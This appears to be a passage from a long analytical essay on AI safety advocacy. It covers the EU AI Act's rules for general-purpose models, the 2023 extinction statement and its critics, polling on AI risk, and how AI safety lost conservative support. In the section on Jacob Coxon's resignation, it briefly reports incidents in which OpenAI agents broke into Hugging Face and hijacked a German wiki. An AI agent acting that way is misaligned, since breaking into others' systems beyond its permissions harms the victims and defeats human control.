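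In October 2022, FLI published a letter in which ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, argued for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)). AI ethics researchers made a similar demand in the AI Now Institute's brief *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, which had more than 50 signatories and whose lead authors included Timnit Gebru. Safety advocates were therefore working with rights groups more than a year before the last-minute rescue that Leicht thinks tied them to unpopular allies.

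The Council settled its position in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. Its text already covered general-purpose systems, and would have applied some of the high-risk duties to systems that people might use in high-risk ways, leaving the Commission to work out the details. In June 2023, Parliament went further and voted for duties on all foundation models, as it called them, whatever their use.

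Mazzini is therefore wrong if he means that nobody had thought of regulating general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. He has a better case about the form of the rules, because negotiators settled on tiers, with stricter duties for more powerful models, only in the autumn of 2023, and fixed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the last weeks of negotiations. He is also not a neutral witness, because the final law departed from some of his original ideas for the Act. Slides from a talk in August 2025 (Mazzini, 2025) list these ideas, including a limited scope and "less is more", neither of which the law followed.

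### The deadlock of November 2023

On 24 October 2023, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission seemed close to agreeing on the tiers, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The talks broke down on 10 November because large member states wanted to drop the tiers. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's whole team walked out because Spain, which chaired the Council, had no clear mandate to negotiate.

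The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure on France, Germany and Italy from their own AI companies, the best known of which were France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Opposition had been building since at least June, when more than 150 European executives, from firms such as Siemens and Renault, attacked Parliament's version in an open letter.

The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish a description of each model, and there would be no penalties at first (Euractiv, 2023). The governments wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted in TechInformed). Parliament rejected this. Another meeting on 27 November, nine days before the last scheduled round of talks, ended without progress on the models (Agence Europe,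 *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*).

The whole law was in danger. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that on the day of the walkout he would have given it a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance. Within a week his estimate was back to about 50%, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. One of Parliament's two lead negotiators called the model rules the most difficult of three disputes. The other two concerned police use of facial recognition and similar technology, and who would enforce the Act.

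IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that late in the marathon December session, the strong disagreement was over law enforcement, so the model rules were not the last obstacle. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and Parliament approved it in March 2024.

The final rules have two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of many open models have lighter duties. The second tier covers models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers also have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. As the Austrian regulator RTR explains, a model can also fall into this tier on other criteria, such as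 its reach, so a model trained with less computation, like DeepSeek's, isn't automatically exempt.

The law nearly failed because of its rules for general-purpose models, but it is hard to blame safety advocates for that. Parliament's negotiators decided to hold out for the rules, and rights groups wanted them to as much as FLI did. Advocates also could not easily have foreseen the danger, because France itself had wanted the models covered in 2022.

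Even when it was clear that the Act might fail, FLI had good reason not to give way. If dropping the model rules would have raised the Act's chance of passing from Zenner's 50% to an illustrative 90%, doing so made sense only for people who thought the Act without those rules was worth more than about 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9) of the Act with them. A group mainly worried about police surveillance might have thought so, but one mainly worried about the most capable models would not.

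### Whether the Act could have left models out

The advocates mainly reply to their critics that a law without model rules would have been obsolete from the start. FLI had argued in May 2022 that software spreads into new uses much faster than the EU can adopt new acts. It also took a more practical argument from ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI. If only uses are regulated, a small European firm that builds a hiring tool on an American model has to answer for flaws in a model it can't inspect.

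The Act's rules on hiring would have applied to a tool built on GPT-4 anyway, so "obsolete" is too strong a word. But rules on declared uses do little about the harms that safety advocates fear most, since terrorists would ignore such rules.

*LLMs meet the AI Act*, an academic article, warns that legislators who write current technology into law have to revise the law too often. The operations threshold is an obvious candidate for revision, although the Commission can change it without a new law.

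Silicon Continent suggests that lawmakers should have dealt with models in a careful, separate process. The main Act would then have avoided the November crisis, but Europe would probably have been left with no model rules. The Act took almost three years from proposal to final vote. At that pace, a separate law proposed in spring 2023 would have come to a vote in early 2026, after the European elections, Trump's return and Europe's turn towards deregulation. The AI liability directive, which FLI supported, was a separate proposal of this kind. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 and abandoned it in February 2025.

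The three governments had offered the other alternative. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that shows how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's pause letter, chaired one of their groups. In its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models promise to assess specific dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, before releasing a model.

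Signing the code of practice was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Under the plan of November 2023, Meta might have had no further obligations after refusing, but under the Act it has the same legal duties as other providers and must show in some other way that it meets them.

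### The campaign to simplify the law

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that became the main text of the campaign for lighter rules. The report gives some support to the charge against the advocates, because it cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above the compute threshold as an example of excessive caution in EU law.

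Calls to "stop the clock" on the Act followed. In early July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the model rules. The Commission refused, and the model duties began to apply on 2 August. That September Draghi also called for a pause, but only in the high-risk rules. In the same speech he said the code of practice had helped clarify what developers had to do.

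The Commission proposed its changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

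| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models already on the market in August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
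| Marking of AI-made content by existing systems | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |

Legislators therefore left alone the part of the Act that safety advocates had fought for. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that even the systemic-risk duties continue as planned. The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model developers. The office will now oversee most products that these companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. The Commission expected to need 53 staff for the new work.

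The main losers were people worried about the present harms of AI. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025), a campaigner at the human rights group ARTICLE 19 linked compute thresholds to "doomer" narratives and argued that they distract regulators from small systems that ruin lives. Her example was a simple program that led the Dutch tax agency to accuse innocent families of benefit fraud. The Act's rules on high-risk uses cover such systems whatever their size, but the Omnibus delayed those rules by 16 months while the rules based on compute went ahead.

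### Why the model rules survived

The official explanation has little to do with safety advocates. The European Commission's proposal blamed a lack of technical standards for proving that high-risk systems comply, and member states' delays in naming the authorities to check them. The final law gives the same reasons. Developers of general-purpose models had neither problem, because the Commission supervises them itself and had published their code of practice three weeks before their duties began. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has since put off formal standards for models to test the code first.

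The Commission's stated reasons may not have been its real ones. It said there were no options worth comparing and carried out no impact assessment, so there is no record of officials considering and rejecting a delay to the model duties. There are other plausible explanations for why those duties weren't delayed. They already applied, and suspending a law in force is more awkward than postponing one. They also fall mainly on a few American companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers and employers. Machinery makers, a powerful European industry, won a partial exemption in the Omnibus.

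Still, both official reasons concern parts of the Act that were in the Commission's first proposal in 2021: the high-risk categories, the reliance on standards and the network of national authorities. An Act with no rules for general-purpose models would have run into the same delays. Even Silicon Continent, which wants drastic changes to the Act, concedes that the rush after ChatGPT cannot explain them.

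The wider campaign to simplify EU rules would almost certainly have happened anyway. White & Case notes that the package containing the Omnibus also proposed changes to the EU's laws on privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing. The Commission has proposed similar bills to cut environmental reporting. AI safety advocates had nothing to do with most of those laws.

The model rules may still have harmed the rest of the Act. They gave its opponents a persuasive story about lawmaking done in panic and haste. *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, by Fredrik Erixon of the think tank ECIPE, starts from Mazzini's complaints about the general-purpose rules and ends by proposing to cancel the whole law. The Commission also had few AI specialists, and the time they spent on the code of practice in 2024 and 2025 may have delayed the guidance that companies needed for high-risk systems. If so, the advocates'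 success partly harmed the rights groups that had helped to win the rules, but nobody has published figures on how the staff divided their time.

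## Extinction warnings, AI ethics researchers and the public

In Brussels, safety advocates and AI ethics researchers wanted much the same rules for general-purpose models. Elsewhere they argued publicly, first about FLI's pause letter and then about a one-sentence warning of human extinction. Some critics of the warning say it drew attention away from the people AI was already harming. Others, including some who also fear extinction, complain that it failed to move the public.

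### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, as Roose (2023) reported for the New York Times in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Dan Hendrycks told him that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it. He said that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

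The preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a similar reason for leading with the worst outcome. People found it difficult to raise the most severe risks, and CAIS wanted to create "common knowledge", so that each worried expert would see how many others were worried too. The organisers wrote in the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring extinction further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in public without seeming eccentric. CAIS was mainly trying to make a fear respectable among experts, journalists and officials, which did not require a mass movement.

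The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms people around the world were already experiencing, and Hendrycks mentioned misinformation as an immediate risk. But the widely quoted sentence did not mention present harms.

### What the ethics researchers objected to

The best-known objection came two months before the statement, in response to FLI's pause letter. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described language models as programs that string likely words together without understanding them. The four published their objection within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded.

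In that reply, DAIR (2023) listed harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build profitable products, synthetic media were spreading quickly, and power was concentrating in a few hands. The four wrote that FLI's letter addressed none of this. That was a little unfair, since they also acknowledged that the letter called for watermarks on AI-generated content, as they had done themselves.

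They also thought the letter flattered the companies, because warning of "powerful digital minds" makes the product sound more capable than it is and makes the machine sound responsible for what its makers do with it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as gig workers, artists and the workers who suffer trauma from filtering the models' outputs.

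This argument holds even if extinction is possible, as long as attention is limited and companies know how to use that. A company whose hiring software discriminates this year loses nothing by agreeing that some future system might be dangerous, and it may even be invited to the meeting where officials discuss that system.

Mitchell put the moral complaint most sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." After the CAIS statement, the objection spread well beyond the four. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that regulators might neglect mass surveillance and military misuse. A Nature editorial that June called for an end to talk of tomorrow's doomsday. The House of Lords later made a similar argument, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital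 Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper also reports a complaint from poorer countries that rich ones minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering.

The philosopher Huw Price asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both AI's present harms and the risk of extinction. Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, was not a neutral party. His title refers to his principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. That is a decent answer to anyone who thinks speculative risks deserve no attention, but it doesn't help much if the problem is scarce attention.

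*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the distraction argument depends on two causal links. Talk of extinction must cause something, such as hype or the prominence of technology executives in policy debates, and that effect must draw attention away from present harms. The first link looks weak for hype, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. The complaint that extinction warnings flatter AI companies is therefore strongest when it concerns executives' prominence in policy debates.

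### An older quarrel that the letters made worse

The disagreement predates 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in Nature in 2016 of a "blind spot" in AI research, and experts interviewed before ChatGPT for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might crowd out pressing issues. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google during a bitter dispute that began over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and had little reason to trust a campaign that courted technology executives.

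Some researchers had tried to reconcile concern about extinction with concern about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the social and political damage of existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. On that view, people who fear extinction have reason to care about present harms even if extinction is their only concern. The paper appeared two months before ChatGPT, and FLI could have used its argument.

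FLI cited the four critics' paper in support of priorities they rejected. It also included a footnote that was easy to criticize because it listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects. FLI meant that society had rightly stopped eugenics, but the critics read the footnote as calling a real historical atrocity merely a potential one. Their reading was uncharitable, but a friendly reader from their field would probably have caught the problem before publication. Two of the experts McLean interviewed thought their colleagues had been too dismissive of AI ethics researchers, and this looks like a small example of that.

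The hostility was mutual. The four called longtermism, the view that shaping the distant future is a leading moral priority, "a dangerous ideology", and said FLI envisioned colonised space and trillions of digital people. FLI probably could not have written anything that month that they would have signed.

CAIS had more warning, since by the end of May it could read how critics had received the pause letter, yet it still published a sentence about extinction alone. It could realistically have added a few words on present harms, as it had already done in its press release. Hendrycks's worry about dilution was a fair reason to leave out a list of 30 policies but a poor reason to leave out a single clause. The clause probably wouldn't have satisfied Bender or Gebru, who had dismissed the pause letter despite its watermarking proposals, but it might have made the statement easier to defend among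 people less invested in the dispute.

### Whether stories about extinction distract people

The distraction claim is partly about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants.

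Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

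| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |

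The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result here that supports the critics. Taken alone, it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about 3.5 (69 × 0.05) would be expected to look significant at the 5% level. Corrected for this, the drop just missed that level, and in June it disappeared. In February, the extinction stories even made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, possibly because one worry spilled over into the other. Participants also still thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

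This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, but a committee with time for only ten hearings has to choose how to divide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise.

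Government decisions don't clearly support the critics either. The EU postponed its rules on hiring and policing but not those for the largest models, yet its official reasons had nothing to do with extinction. Britain's institute dropped its promise to study bias when ministers turned it towards security in 2025, but by then talk of extinction had fallen out of favour. To prove that extinction warnings distracted governments, critics would need to identify a measure against present harms that officials gave up because they were busy with extinction, and the usual examples don't show that.

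### Whether extinction moves people to act

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, makes a separate complaint, that warnings of extinction don't rally anyone. The founder accepts the danger but thinks campaigners should begin with harms that people can see. The essay relies mostly on research from two organisations.

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Extinction came last among their worries. The foundation's July 2025 press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes five groups close to taking civic action. The survey measured people's stated concerns and did not present them with persuasive arguments for or against any position.

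In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in their own lives to connect to the end of the world. Trippenbach and Scala both work at Seismic, and a co-author works at Blue State, a campaign agency. Seismic's earlier survey and this message test are therefore not independent, and both come from organisations whose business is mobilising people.

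The other organisation is Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director asked donors for $52,750 to run experiments in Britain and the United States. According to the essay, the British trial came out in March 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms of AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index is presumably relative, since the top subject scored exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. The trial is still the best evidence for the essay's claim, at least in Britain, because it was randomised, came from a different group and ranked extinction last, as Seismic's work did.

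Other parts of the essay are weaker. It contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's largest march with the 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the residents were opposing a local decision they could stop. The essay also cites Seismic for a fall in concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years. A single survey can't measure a fall, so that figure must come from a comparison with an older poll, and a change of wording could explain some of the difference. Pew's broader question about concern showed no comparable fall over the same period.

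Extinction warnings can still change what people believe. Researchers surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unchecked AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their responses are weak evidence of how the average voter would react. In a smaller pilot by Wilson, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80% then said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, though self-reports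 of this kind tend to overstate persuasion.

So people may come to believe the warning and still not join protests. That is a serious problem for PauseAI, which needs crowds. It matters less for CAIS, which sought respectability, or for ControlAI, a British campaign group. The essay acknowledges that ControlAI's three staff used the extinction argument to get more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

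### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

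Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post.

Coxon and Hubinger made narrower claims than the panic they caused would suggest. Both were worried about later systems that might improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and Hubinger agreed.

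Most people will tell a pollster that AI should slow down, but far fewer will choose a candidate over it. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In Shor's polling, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% said the same of widespread job losses. Mowshowitz also cites a social media post reporting that nearly eight in ten respondents to another poll supported slowing or stopping AI, though the post doesn't name the pollster. Yet Shor said AI now ranked 22nd out of 39 among voters' concerns, about level with crime.

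Politicians moved faster than that ranking suggests. Soares, MIRI's president, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington that month to see one representative, about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do. Soares and Yudkowsky's book had already convinced Representative Casar, who was ready with a bill. Casar is only one legislator, but his case shows that the bluntest version of the argument can persuade someone with power.

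The critics of 2023 were unimpressed. Prospect pointed out that Coxon was a junior researcher repeating warnings that Nick Bostrom and others had made for years, and complained that journalists assumed the makers of a technology know best. Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that rules built around "a future fantasy" would overlook where power really lies. Others read Hubinger's post as marketing. Anthropic was due to sell shares weeks later at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

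Bender's point about expertise is sound. Three years of pretraining work teach someone a lot about models but little about how societies cope with dangerous inventions. The marketing theory fits Coxon badly, because he had left after four months and Anthropic's staff must stay six before any stock vests, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* explains. Stilgoe's phrase had also become less apt since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack was nothing like extinction, but it was a loss of control with a real victim. Bender and Gebru's 2023 demand that builders answer for what their systems do applies to it directly.

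### Messenger, event or wording

Coxon's warning described the same danger as the CAIS statement and was, if anything, blunter. If the word "extinction" had put people off in 2023, it should have done so again. The different reactions are therefore more likely to be due to the messenger or the circumstances than to the wording.

The advocates had credible messengers in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google that May to speak freely, and he signed the extinction statement. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it and kept building AI, which made it easy to suspect hype. Coxon named his employers, accused them and gave up money, so readers had less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

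The attack on Hugging Face doesn't explain the surge by itself either. OpenAI disclosed it in July, seven weeks before Coxon's post, but by Shor's measure one week after the resignation matched the entire preceding year, including the summer. Many people were already worried about AI before then. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third named AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration. Many Americans were also already angry about jobs, power bills and data centers.

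Most likely, Coxon became a focus for unease that was already growing, and the summer's incidents made him believable, though one pollster's weekly figures can't prove this. According to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026), Reuters had reported only days earlier that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and some of the rise may be due to that story.

In 2023 the advocates could have looked for more people like Coxon, who had something to lose by speaking, and relied less on chief executives. They could not produce an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Waiting for one before mentioning extinction would have meant keeping quiet about a danger they believed in, on the chance that a warning would come in time.

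## How AI safety lost, and partly kept, conservative support

Six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Leicht had warned in early 2025 that voters and officials associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to hurt the cause. That association dates partly from 2023, when advocates worked with a Democratic administration and relied on donors who mostly favoured Democrats. But Republicans had been worried about AI before then, and many remained worried.

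### Republican concern before the split

In Pew's surveys before 2024, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. Republican politicians also joined early efforts to regulate it. Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democrat proposed licensing, and two of the four senators in Schumer's group were Republicans. John Thune of South Dakota, who later became majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have required developers of the riskiest systems to certify that they met federal standards.

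As late as May 2024, *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described a divide that crossed party lines, between politicians who trusted government to manage AI's risks and those who feared that rules would protect big companies from competition. Thune had not supported Klobuchar's bills on tech competition, but he joined her on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one.

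Most of these politicians were thinking about AI in general, not extinction. But in a television interview that February, Trump had said that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there.

### How safety became a Biden cause

Biden's executive order on AI combined safety-test reporting with provisions on civil rights and equity. In December 2023 Trump promised to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Two months later, Google's Gemini image generator drew black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms, because Google had tuned it to show a diverse range of people. Google apologised and temporarily stopped it from drawing people.

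AI companies used the word "safety" for both this kind of tuning and work on weapons and loss of control. Conservatives already angry about social media moderation could easily take a government AI safety institute for another attempt to police speech. JD Vance, then a senator, wrote in March 2024 that one of AI's biggest risks was that partisans would use it to spread left-wing bias. Senator Ted Cruz called federal safety standards part of a plan to control speech.

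In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to support AI rooted in free speech and to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". They did not mention extinction. Vance's Paris speech the following February is better known for dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", but he also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. He told governments to be suspicious when large companies asked for safety rules.

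The advocates had not asked for most of what these conservatives disliked, though they defended the Biden order that contained it. Their donors and staff strengthened their association with Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was a major Democratic donor. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a think tank that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order. Anthropic later hired the first director of Biden's AI safety institute.

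### Hidden donors and manufactured fear

Brian Chau, who led a group opposed to AI regulation, made an early version of the conservative case in his newsletter, From the New World, while SB 1047 was pending. He argued that lawmakers had heard only from groups funded by effective altruists, because university researchers and companies had seen little reason to lobby before that bill. He wrote that politicians of both parties became more optimistic once other experts spoke up.

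Chau also accused the advocates of changing their story. He said people who wanted to slow AI because they feared extinction had begun to present their plans as protection against bioterrorism. He quoted MIRI's remark that many people at other groups agree with MIRI but say a "watered-down version" in public. One of McLean's readers had voiced a similar suspicion from inside the safety community, so it did not come only from partisans.

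David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, popularized the charge about donors. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to frighten the public (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The figure comes from researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few effective altruist donors. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

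The funding is indeed concentrated, and Ngo had warned that this would provoke such resistance. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is much weaker. He pointed out that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. But in the Ipsos polls Kraus cites, Americans grew slightly more optimistic during the years when the campaign was said to be frightening them. A student who writes about effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which differ from the fears the billionaires talk about.

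### World government and China

Some conservatives also complain that the advocates would hand control of American technology to an international body and let China catch up. The pro-Trump newsletter Dossier attacked Amodei's September 2026 essay as a plan for "a U.N. for AI" and "unilateral disarmament", and predicted that the cost of complying with new rules would shut out smaller companies. Its editor, Jordan Schachtel, advises a political fund set up with Sacks's blessing, according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026).

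PauseAI and MIRI want international control of AI, so this complaint describes them fairly. The charge of "unilateral disarmament" is inaccurate because they want China to stop too, though a conservative can still reasonably doubt that China would keep an agreement to stop.

The charge of weakness towards China also fits awkwardly with Trump's own policy. Many safety advocates favour strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the powerful H200 there. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Trump might be the most dovish president on China for some time.

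### What the critics were attacking

The main critics differ on whether conservatives objected mainly to the prediction of extinction or to the donors or proposed rules. Advocates could have changed the donors or the rules and kept the warning, but if the prediction was the main objection, they could have won conservatives over only by talking about something else.

| Critic | Does he dispute the danger? | What else does he attack? |
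|---|---|---|
| Chau, 2024 | Yes, as science fiction | EA donors and SB 1047 |
| Vance, 2025 and 2026 | No, he grants that AI has risks | Companies that ask for rules, biased AI and world governance |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser, August 2025 | Partly, he said events had disproved imminent AGI | The distraction he thought the idea had caused |
| Sacks, November 2025 | He calls the public's fear manufactured | EA donors |
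| Sacks, September 2026 | Not at first, but he took up Trump's "hoax" line within days | Companies' motives and their proposed rules |
| Trump, September 2026 | Yes | Democrats, global controls and anything that might help China |

Krishnan's argument was about timing, and rapid progress since then has made his confidence look premature. Sacks's reply to Amodei is the clearest example of an objection to remedies. The Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) quotes him telling the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to slow down. He objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could slow down together, and to replacing product liability with government approval. He suspected they wanted to avoid being sued for a damaging cyberattack.

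Trump called AI dangerous in 2024 and disputed the danger only after people began to demand a slowdown that could hurt his economic plans. Advocates' use of the word "extinction" hadn't changed in between, so his reversal is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks better wording would have helped.

### The Senate's vote on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she hadn't noticed when she voted for the bill. Cruz led the effort to pass a version of the ban in the Senate, where he tied it to federal broadband money.

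Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban on state AI laws would hurt children and Nashville's musicians, whose voices her state had protected from AI imitation. She agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws that protected them. Child-safety groups and Steve Bannon's allies attacked the compromise, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. She then helped lead the amendment that removed the ban. Hawley had opposed the ban throughout, and 17 Republican governors had signed a letter against it. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

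Republicans agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed, and others probably also saw no point in defending it by then. Most opponents cared about children, artists or states' rights, so the vote isn't evidence that Republican senators feared extinction. It did show that Republicans would resist the technology industry even when the White House wanted them to help it. Hawley went further that September, when he and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems before release.

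After Congress again declined to pre-empt state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered burdensome. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that a president can't cancel a state law by order, and he kept pressing for his own AI rules. Trump's order also said the federal law he wanted should leave state child-safety rules alone, a concession to the people who had beaten the ban.

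### Populists, religious conservatives and the tech right

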